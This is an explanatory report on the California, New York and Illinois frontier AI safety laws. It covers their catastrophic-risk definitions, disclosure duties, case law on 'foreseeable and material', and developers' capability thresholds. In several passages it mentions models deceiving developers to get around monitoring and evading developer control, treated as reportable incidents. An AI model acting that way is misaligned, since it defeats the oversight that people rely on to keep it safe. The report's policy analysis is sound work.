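# Assessing the risk of mass casualties and billion-dollar damage before a frontier AI model is released

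## What the laws require before a model is released

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, and few companies can afford to train one. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law about the catastrophic harm such models could cause. All three set the same threshold for a catastrophe, which is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property loss or damage. By the day they release a new model, the largest developers must publish a summary of how they assessed the risk of contributing to such an incident and what they concluded. They normally have to make this assessment before the model has harmed anyone, and none of the three laws gives a figure for how likely an incident must be before it counts.

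California passed the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version, S8828, on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), finds that the amendments brought the act close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois was third, with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier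 AI*. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some duties start in 2028.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma, in which legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. To address this, California let the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management and required them to disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies some power to check the claims.

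### Outcome, hazard and risk

An outcome is harm that has happened, and a hazard is something that could lead to harm. A risk combines the probability of harm over some period with how severe that harm would be.

A tank of chlorine at the edge of a town is a hazard, and a leak that kills 60 residents is an outcome. The risk depends on the valves, the staff and the wind as well as the chlorine, so two towns with identical tanks can face very different risks. If the yearly chance of the fatal leak is 1 in 10,000 in one town and 1 in 100 in the other, the second town's risk is a hundred times greater. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.006 expected deaths a year in the first town and 0.6 in the second. But a plant with a 1 in 10 yearly chance of killing six people also has 0.6 expected deaths a year, and six deaths is far below a threshold of 50. A law that sets a casualty figure for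 a single incident is aimed at rare, large events, which an average doesn't distinguish from smaller, more frequent ones.

For an AI model, the hazard is a capability, such as the ability to guide someone with little training through producing a pathogen. The outcome, deaths and injuries, also depends on many things the developer does not control and mostly cannot observe, including whether someone with the intent uses the model, whether that person obtains the materials, whether the model's safeguards hold, and whether the police notice in time.

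A developer cannot directly measure a model against the casualty figure of 50 on release day, because even a very dangerous model has caused no deaths by then. A laboratory can test whether a model answers hard virology questions, but no test can count future victims. To use the figure, someone has to set out the steps that could lead from a measurable result to 50 casualties and estimate the probability of each step.

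SB 53 uses the ideas of hazard, risk and outcome, though it does not label them. The text of the act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to look for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", which are hazards. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a risk. Developers must also report certain events to the state, including harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which is an outcome. Another reportable event is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test built to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased. Such deception is evidence about the probability of harm, and developers must report it even if nobody is hurt.

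### Which developers and which harms

The laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour), so a model that began below the threshold can cross it after its original training run, as Cooley points out. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

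Only large developers, those with revenue above the threshold, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments at release. A start-up with little revenue that trained an equally powerful model would only have to publish a release date, contact details, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It would still have to report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

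To count as a catastrophic risk, a scenario must meet every condition in the definition. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk". Any probability requirement in the law comes from those two adjectives, which none of the acts defines. The developer's building, storage, use or deployment of the model must materially contribute to the harm. The harm must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. It must also come from a single incident, so ten separate attacks that each killed ten people would not qualify under this wording, although together they would kill 100. Finally, the model must be doing one of three listed things.

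One route is giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, even if a human is fully in charge and the model only advises. Another is carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That qualifier seems to exclude a billion-dollar hack that a criminal directs step by step, though the clause covers the same hack if the model runs it on its own. The last route is evading the control of the developer or user. The act does not require this conduct to amount to a crime, only that the incident cause harm on the stated scale.

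The definition of catastrophic risk excludes some risks even when the harm would be large enough. The most important exclusion covers information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the statutory term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A chatbot that repeats a library textbook therefore adds no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. But a developer cannot rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same answer, since that chatbot is also a foundation model. The acts also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

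The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (S8828) copies these figures, routes and exclusions. New York's legislators had first set the casualty figure at 100 or more people, but lowered it to more than 50 in the rewrite. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, likewise defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident by one of the three routes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states, and comparing the three texts supports this. Property includes intangible property, but both New York and Illinois exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares from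 the $1 billion.

### The duties in order of time

A large developer's first duty is to write a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The developer must publish the framework on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the use of national and international standards, the role of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) against theft, the response to safety incidents, and internal governance. The developer must review it at least once a year.

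Under SB 53, a developer's framework must describe its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer may set these thresholds in several tiers. The law defines the outcome of concern using a figure of 50 casualties, but the developer decides what level of ability in chemistry or hacking to use as a proxy for that outcome. The framework must also explain what mitigations follow from the assessment results.

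The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Here, "deploy" means giving outsiders access to the model so that they can use it, alter it, copy it or build it into other software. Giving an outside laboratory access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so outside testers can examine a model before the duties that come with release apply.

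The developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying the model. It can therefore release both at the same time, and no official has to read the report first. A large developer's report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the framework required. The developer may include this information in the system card or model card, the technical document commonly issued with a new model. It may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them as far as those concerns permit.

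Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, whether or not they release the models. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A company can use a model internally for months before release, to write code or run experiments, and the model could escape its control during that time. Unlike the summaries of release risks, which the public can see, these summaries are exempt from public records requests.

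| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework duty from 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework must do | Describe how the developer "approaches" each topic | Describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic | Describe how the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Risk summaries at release | Yes | Yes | Yes, in machine-readable form |
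| Recipient of internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who sets a schedule other than quarterly | The developer | The developer, if the office agrees | The developer, if the agency agrees |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
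| Ban on release above a stated level of risk | None | None | None |

Illinois requires a framework from 1 January 2028, but its subsection on transparency reports has no starting date of its own, so the reporting duty appears to begin when the act takes effect, a year earlier. During that year, a large developer would have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This probably makes little practical difference, because a company of that size will already have a framework for California.

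### A duty to follow one's own method

These steps require a developer to describe a method and then follow it, but not to keep its risk below any particular level. Suppose two companies build models with the same dangerous skill in biology. One commits in its framework not to release such a model until specified safeguards pass specified tests, while the other commits to weighing the evidence and applying appropriate mitigations. If both release without the safeguards, the first has broken the law by failing to comply with its own framework, but the second very likely has not. The law binds a company more tightly when its promises are more exact, so a cautious legal department has some reason to prefer vague ones.

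Under all three acts, a developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the acts do not require it to publish the change before acting on it.

New York's law is slightly stricter. California and Illinois require a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A framework that consisted of general assurances might satisfy California's law but not New York's. New York's act does not define "in detail", but Cooley note that the new office in the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, a power with no similar counterpart in California. The office could therefore specify how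 much detail is enough. The added wording still applies only to the quality of the description, so a company could meet it by describing in detail a method that tolerates a lot of risk.

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, and a month later the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as a measure that would bar the release of models posing certain risks. The version that Hochul signed that December prohibited large developers from deploying a model where this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This prohibition didn't set a numerical threshold either, but it would have given the state a ground for objecting to a release even if the company's own framework permitted it. The March 2026 rewrite removed the prohibition. Large developers must now file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs before they may develop, deploy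 or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. Illinois has a similar rule. A high estimate of risk does not by itself make it unlawful to operate a model in either state.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This ban does not close this gap, because a company could truthfully publish a high estimate of catastrophic risk, release the model as its framework allowed, and still comply with these provisions.

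*What Is California's AI Safety Law*, a Brookings article, argues that the catastrophic risk standard in SB 53 creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". But the law's operative sections contain no general duty to be careful. The nearest support is in the legislative findings, which say that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings explain a law's purpose and impose no obligation by themselves. The Brookings reading fits better if it means that a court can hold a company to the care it has promised, and the article acknowledges that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. The New York and Illinois acts both provide that their duties add to those under other law, so an injured person's ordinary negligence claims survive.

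Requiring only disclosure is defensible. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three acts for the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. A fixed list of tests written into SB 53 in 2025 might well have been obsolete within a year. That argument supports letting developers choose their methods, but it is a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable, because that decision depends less on the state of the technology.

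### Amendments and challenges up to December 2026

New York's act has changed the most of the three since it was first signed, because of the March 2026 rewrite. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer"; the list does not include "catastrophic risk". On 7 December 2026 Californian lawmakers introduced a package that, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, create safety standards and ensure plans for the emergency shutdown of unsafe systems. Senator Josh Becker also announced, in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, a bill meant to keep safety in step with growing capabilities. These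 bills are still proposals, and SB 53 remains in force as enacted.

The federal executive has opposed state regulation of AI, but so far its action in court has targeted a Colorado law. An executive order of 11 December 2025 led to a Justice Department task force whose main job is to challenge state AI laws, as Baker Botts explain in *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. In the department's memorandum setting it up, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the Attorney General repeated the President's complaint about a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The department then joined a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had filed on 9 April 2026 against Colorado's AI Act, a separate law whose duties extend to employers. Proskauer, in *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, believe this was the government's first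 attempt under the order to have a state AI law struck down. Colorado's was the only state AI law that the order singled out, as Axios noted in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). No comparable suit against the California, New York or Illinois acts had come to public notice by early December 2026.

Congress could override all three state laws, and members of both chambers have drafted bills that would. A bipartisan House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft, which Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would also override state AI laws, but it would put AI companies under a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.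 Neither draft has become law. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, after which Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to persist but consider a federal standard possible. More states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks.

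## What "foreseeable and material" means when no number is given

The acts define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work "will materially contribute" to large-scale harm from a "single incident", but they do not define those phrases. A developer that puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 therefore has no statutory figure to compare its estimate with. It has to guess which older body of law a court would borrow from, and the main candidates differ.

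### The wording of the definition

"Foreseeable" covers what a developer could have known, not only what it actually foresaw, so a company that skipped its tests should not be able to plead ignorance of what they would have revealed. California's legislators also named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in SB 53's findings, so a company would struggle to argue that nobody could have anticipated such an incident. The enacted findings are weaker than those in an earlier draft, though. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a July hearing, reprinted a draft that cited "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks. In the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, legislators wrote only that "there is concern".

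"Material" concerns size. It describes both the risk and, as "materially", the model's part in causing the harm, and a scenario has to be material in both respects. If a gang uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in its plan to poison a reservoir, the risk of mass casualties may be serious, but the model's contribution is trivial. A model that could design a lethal pathogen from start to finish would make a decisive contribution, but the risk might still be too small to matter if almost nobody would ever try to use it that way.

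Courts set a fairly low bar for the causal part. California's standard jury instructions describe a substantial factor in causing harm as one that is more than remote or trivial and need not be the only cause. In a Scottish case, *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), the House of Lords held that any contribution to a worker's lung disease was material if it was more than negligible. Under either test, expert help with one hard step in making a weapon would probably be enough, even if the attacker did everything else. The word "will" only identifies the event at risk, as in "a risk that it will rain", so the harm need not be certain.

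It is less clear whether a contribution can be material if the attacker would have succeeded anyway. The March 2024 version of SB 1047, the Californian bill that preceded SB 53, covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). SB 53 has no such phrase. The Assembly committee presented its definition as a response to Governor Gavin Newsom's expert working group, which had advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups replied that the definition did not focus on marginal risk, because it also covered dangers that computers and the internet already pose. Legislators later excluded publicly available information, which partly answers the complaint. But a court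 could still find a model's contribution material even if a corrupt chemist would have given the attacker the same help for a fee.

The bill's drafting history helps interpret "single incident". In July 2025 the bill counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which the trade groups called contradictory. Only "single incident" remained when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote its second *SB 53* analysis (2025) for a hearing on 11 September. Courts often treat the deletion of words from a bill as a sign that legislators rejected them. Suppose a model acting on its own steals $10 million from each of 150 companies over a month. Under the July wording, that is very plausibly one scheme worth $1.5 billion. Under the enacted wording, the state would have to persuade a judge that the 150 thefts were one incident. An infectious disease is an easier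 case because the harm only has to arise from a single incident, so one release of a pathogen that infected thousands of people over several months should qualify.

### Tests a court could borrow

Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will help someone carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people. Assume the help would be expert-level and clearly a material contribution. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year. The only open question is whether a risk of this size is "foreseeable and material".

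Negligence law is the most useful guide to foreseeability. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a man in a roadside phone booth saw a car coming towards him and could not get out in time. The telephone company argued that it could not have foreseen the crash. The California Supreme Court left the question to a jury and explained that an event is foreseeable if it is "likely enough in the setting of modern life" for a reasonably thoughtful person to take it into account, even if it will probably not happen. A thoughtful person would probably take account of a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths, especially after calculating it, so the hypothetical risk looks foreseeable.

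The same court has been more demanding when a criminal causes the harm. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), a woman raped by an intruder in the shop where she worked argued that the shopping centre should have employed security guards. The court held that such a burdensome duty requires a high degree of foreseeability, which a plaintiff can rarely if ever prove without similar earlier crimes on the premises. A developer could argue that the same reasoning applies to the hypothetical, because the attacker is a third party, strong safeguards are expensive, and no similar attack has happened before. But that argument would make almost every first catastrophe unforeseeable, which is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires companies to assess catastrophes before any has occurred.

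A risk can be foreseeable and still too small to act on. The House of Lords decided *Bolton v. Stone* (1951) on this basis, after a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside a cricket ground. Batsmen had hit balls into that road about six times in thirty years. The judges held that the club could foresee it happening again, but that the chance of injury was so slight that a reasonable club could disregard it. The decision does not bind American courts, but it shows why a risk must be more than foreseeable to meet the definition. If every foreseeable risk were material, the word "material" would add nothing, and courts try to avoid readings that make a word redundant.

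The Hand formula brings in severity. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the loss if one happened (L). The owner is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

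B < P × L.

If each death in the hypothetical is valued at $10 million, a little below the values that US federal agencies use, then L is $10 billion and P × L is $1 million a year. The developer should adopt a safeguard that removes the whole risk for $600,000 a year, but need not adopt one that costs $5 million. For a safeguard that halves the risk, the limit is $500,000. The formula has no minimum probability, so if the chance were 1 in a million, the developer should still spend up to $10,000 a year on precautions. Because P × L is an average, it gives no special weight to large incidents.

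The formula fits SB 53 badly because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk does not include B, the burden of taking precautions. Hand was deciding whether someone had behaved unreasonably, which depends on what else they could have done and how burdensome it would have been. Whether a risk is material does not obviously depend on how burdensome it would be to reduce. A court could use P × L alone to measure the risk's size, but it would then need a cut-off, and neither Hand nor the statute supplies one.

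US securities law has a test for whether an event that may never happen is "material". In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that materiality depends on balancing the "indicated probability" that the event will occur and its "anticipated magnitude", a test it took from an appeals court's 1968 decision in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*. A manufacturer had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks and then announced a merger, and shareholders who had sold after the denials sued. The Court rejected the company's argument that merger talks are immaterial until the parties agree on price and structure. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), it rejected another bright-line rule, holding that reports of people losing their sense of smell after using a cold remedy could be material without being statistically significant.

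Under *Basic*, a very small probability can count if the event is large enough, so the hypothetical risk could be material. Whether it is depends largely on whose judgement the court adopts. Securities law uses the judgement of a reasonable investor, who might consider an expected loss of $1 million a year, at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's revenue, unimportant. A resident of the threatened city, or the official who plans for its emergencies, would probably want to know about the risk. Since SB 53 exists to inform the public and the state, the judgement of either seems a better standard than a shareholder's, but the legislators did not specify whose to use.

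*Basic* seems the most natural of these tests to borrow. SB 53 is a disclosure law, as securities law largely is, and it bans "materially false or misleading" statements in language that securities lawyers would recognise. Courts also prefer to give a repeated word one meaning throughout a statute. A serious objection is that *Basic* weighs magnitude because the events companies disclose vary from trivial to enormous, whereas the definition of catastrophic risk already sets a minimum magnitude. A developer could argue that "material" must therefore refer to probability alone, and that 1 in 10,000 is too unlikely. But harm above the threshold still ranges from 51 casualties to millions, and it would be odd to require the same likelihood across that whole range. Weighing magnitude makes better policy, but a judge who reads statutes narrowly could side with the developer.

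### Information that is already public

SB 53's exclusion for information already public in "a substantially similar form" applies even when the risk is large and likely. In July 2025 the trade groups asked for exclusions covering publicly available data and non-material contributions, and both were in the bill by September. The final version of SB 1047 had a similar but narrower exclusion, limited to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find. SB 53 doesn't have that limit, so a developer might count an obscure thesis as public information even if only a specialist would know to look for it.

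The hard cases depend on what counts as a "substantially similar form". Suppose that every step in making a toxin appears somewhere in forty published papers, and a model assembles the steps into one set of instructions, corrects the errors and adapts the recipe to the user's equipment. Those instructions are not public, even though each fact is. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave some support for treating the assembled version as new when it contrasted a search engine, which might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model that can synthesise the information and guide the user through production. On that view, a developer cannot rely on the exclusion merely because the separate facts in an answer are available online.

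The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't apply to a model that breaks into a power company's network by itself, even if every technique it uses is in a textbook. The exclusion has a gap because a public forum is arguably a source other than a foundation model. If a user posts a chatbot's dangerous answer on one, the next developer whose model gives the same answer could claim the exclusion.

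### When a developer decides that a risk is immaterial

The definition is circular. Many of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which must be material, but a developer has to assess a risk before it can know whether it is material. If the developer in the hypothetical concludes that a 1 in 10,000 risk is immaterial, it could announce that its model poses no catastrophic risk. That statement would be true on the developer's reading of the law, and if a court disagreed, the developer could still argue that it had made the statement reasonably and in good faith. It might also argue that it has no "assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use to send to the state.

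Read literally, the definition would remain circular even after a disaster. If a customer used the model's advice to kill 1,000 people, the developer would have to report harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". But it could argue that the risk had been immaterial, so no catastrophic risk had materialised. The other reportable incidents involve tampering with or theft of the model's weights, loss of control over the model, or deception by it, and a customer following accurate advice fits none of them. A court would surely try to avoid this result.

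The sensible reading of "assessment of catastrophic risk" is an inquiry into whether such a risk exists, just as a cancer test is still a cancer test when the result is negative. On this reading, a large developer must summarise its assessment at release and give the result even when it finds nothing material, so the public can at least see that it checked.

The framework duty mostly avoids this circularity. A large developer's framework must cover thresholds for capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk and mitigations for "the potential for" such risks, so the duty applies even if no one has found a risk to be material. The circularity returns when the developer chooses the thresholds. A company that treats any risk below 1 in 100 as immaterial can set them much higher than one that uses a cutoff of 1 in a million.

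Earlier drafts of SB 53 dealt with this better in some respects. At the start of July 2025, the bill required a developer to publish its reasons for releasing a model only "if the deployment would pose a catastrophic risk", which gave developers an incentive to find that it would not. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing that condition, so that developers would have to publish their reasons for every release. It also proposed that developers report to the Attorney General when a model first reached one of their own danger thresholds. Neither requirement is in the final act. Large developers now have to summarise their assessments and results, but the act does not separately require them to explain why they released the model.

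The wording also affects employees who want to raise an alarm. The July bill protected those with reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk". By September they needed reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk had created a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. Before speaking up, an engineer alarmed by a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths must therefore consider whether a court would find the belief reasonable on all of those points. The trade groups called the clause's terms inherently subjective and asked for a "brightline threshold".

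### From "unreasonable" to "material"

The authors of the earlier bills used a different adjective, and they attached a ban to it.

| Text | Casualty figure | Damage figure | Wording of the risk | Ban on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | "Unreasonable risk" | Yes |
| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | "Unreasonable risk" | Yes |
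| SB 53, early July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" | No |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" | No |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" | No |

SB 1047 began with a very strict test, which required a developer to determine before training a model whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. If not, the developer had to adopt safeguards and could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer in the hypothetical could hardly have excluded that possibility, but it might have persuaded a court that the remaining risk was reasonable.

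Critics disliked this wording from the start. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, but it was concerned about the term's meaning because it appeared in so many of the bill's definitions. The committee wanted "concrete benchmarks". Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill but thought the $500 million figure would be extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. It argued that a system able to attack critical infrastructure should trigger precautions whether or not anyone could verify the size of the damage.

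Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for regulating models by size and cost regardless of where people used them, and for lacking "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not list the wording of the risk standard among his objections. The working group he then convened emphasised transparency, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built SB 53 around disclosure.

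New York's legislators kept the older approach for longer. Besides its ban on release, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which both chambers passed that June, required safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But its definition of critical harm set a demanding test of causation when a human attacker intervened. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the attacker's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities, and it had to be possible to prevent or reduce it through better design or security. "Probable" is the closest any of these texts comes to a statement of likelihood. Read literally, it would exclude the hypothetical attack, since an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year is not probable. Tort lawyers use the phrase more loosely than that, but the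 original ban may still have been weaker against terrorism than it looked.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with California's law, and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise. In her signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, Hochul called the changes "certain clarifications" and did not mention the ban. The New York State Senate's amending bill removed both the ban and the special test for human attackers. Maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

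Replacing "unreasonable" with "material" made the definition broader in one respect, although it no longer comes with a ban on release. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on the burden of precautions, as in the Hand formula, but whether it is material does not. A developer could therefore defend a release under the earlier wording by showing that further safeguards would have cost too much, whereas cost is now no reason to leave a risk out of the published assessment.

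In July 2025, amendments by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lowered California's casualty threshold from 100 to 50. The committee discussed most of its other changes at length but gave no reason for this one, and elsewhere in the same document it still praised the 100-person threshold for capturing "only the most dire situations". The lower threshold brings smaller incidents within the law but does not change how likely they must be.

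Neither the committee's two analyses nor Hochul's memo explains why the bill contains no probability. Chamber of Progress had complained that the definition "lacks clear and objective thresholds", but in the letters that the committee printed, neither it nor the trade groups proposed a number. The committee comes closest to an explanation when it remarks that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Legislators who let companies choose the method may see little point in setting a threshold, and in 2025 they would have had little evidence for choosing 1 in 1,000 over 1 in a million. The drawback is that two developers with the same estimate for the same kind of model can honestly report opposite conclusions because they read the law differently.

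## How developers replace the casualty figure with capability thresholds

Developers can't measure the deaths a model might cause before it is released, so they test for abilities that would make mass casualties plausible, such as coaching an amateur through the production of a nerve agent. They also set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they will add safeguards or stop work. The practice predates SB 53: Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks of this kind in late 2023, and about a dozen companies now have one.

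### From a harm to a level of ability

A developer begins by choosing a harm. Its analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model might help to cause it, or they can start from something the model does well and ask how a person might misuse it. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) found that good analysis usually combines the two. The report is the Frontier Model Forum's survey of practice at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies are Forum members, so the survey is a reliable guide to what they do but not an independent judgement of it.

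Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI fully tracks an ability only if the company can identify a causal route to severe harm, tests can measure the ability, nobody could cause the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Because it requires a test, OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons only as a subject for further research. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. SB 53 covers both kinds of weapon whether or not a test exists.

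The developer then describes the pathway from the model to the harm in enough detail to find the step that an attacker could not manage alone. The Forum lists expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and the history of similar technologies among the ways to do this. For a known biological weapon, the attacker might lack money, a laboratory, a sample of the pathogen or skill. OpenAI bases its threshold on the view that most would-be attackers lack skill, which a language model can supply.

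A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. "Counterfactual" means that the help must go beyond what the novice could get from the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a new agent as dangerous as those on the US government's list of the worst biological threats, or if it could carry out the whole engineering process through connected equipment without a human.

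Finally, the developer sets requirements for models that reach each threshold. A model that reaches High in biology needs strong protection against theft while OpenAI is developing it and strong safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. It also distinguishes the capability threshold from a later decision about whether a model that has crossed it is safe enough to release with its safeguards. That decision is about risk, since it depends on how well the safeguards work and how well society could cope with an attack. Companies describe it in much looser terms. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

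### The levels that companies have set

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July is aimed at harms far larger than the statutory ones. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A model reaches the policy's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree would count as a basic background.

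The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic's baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

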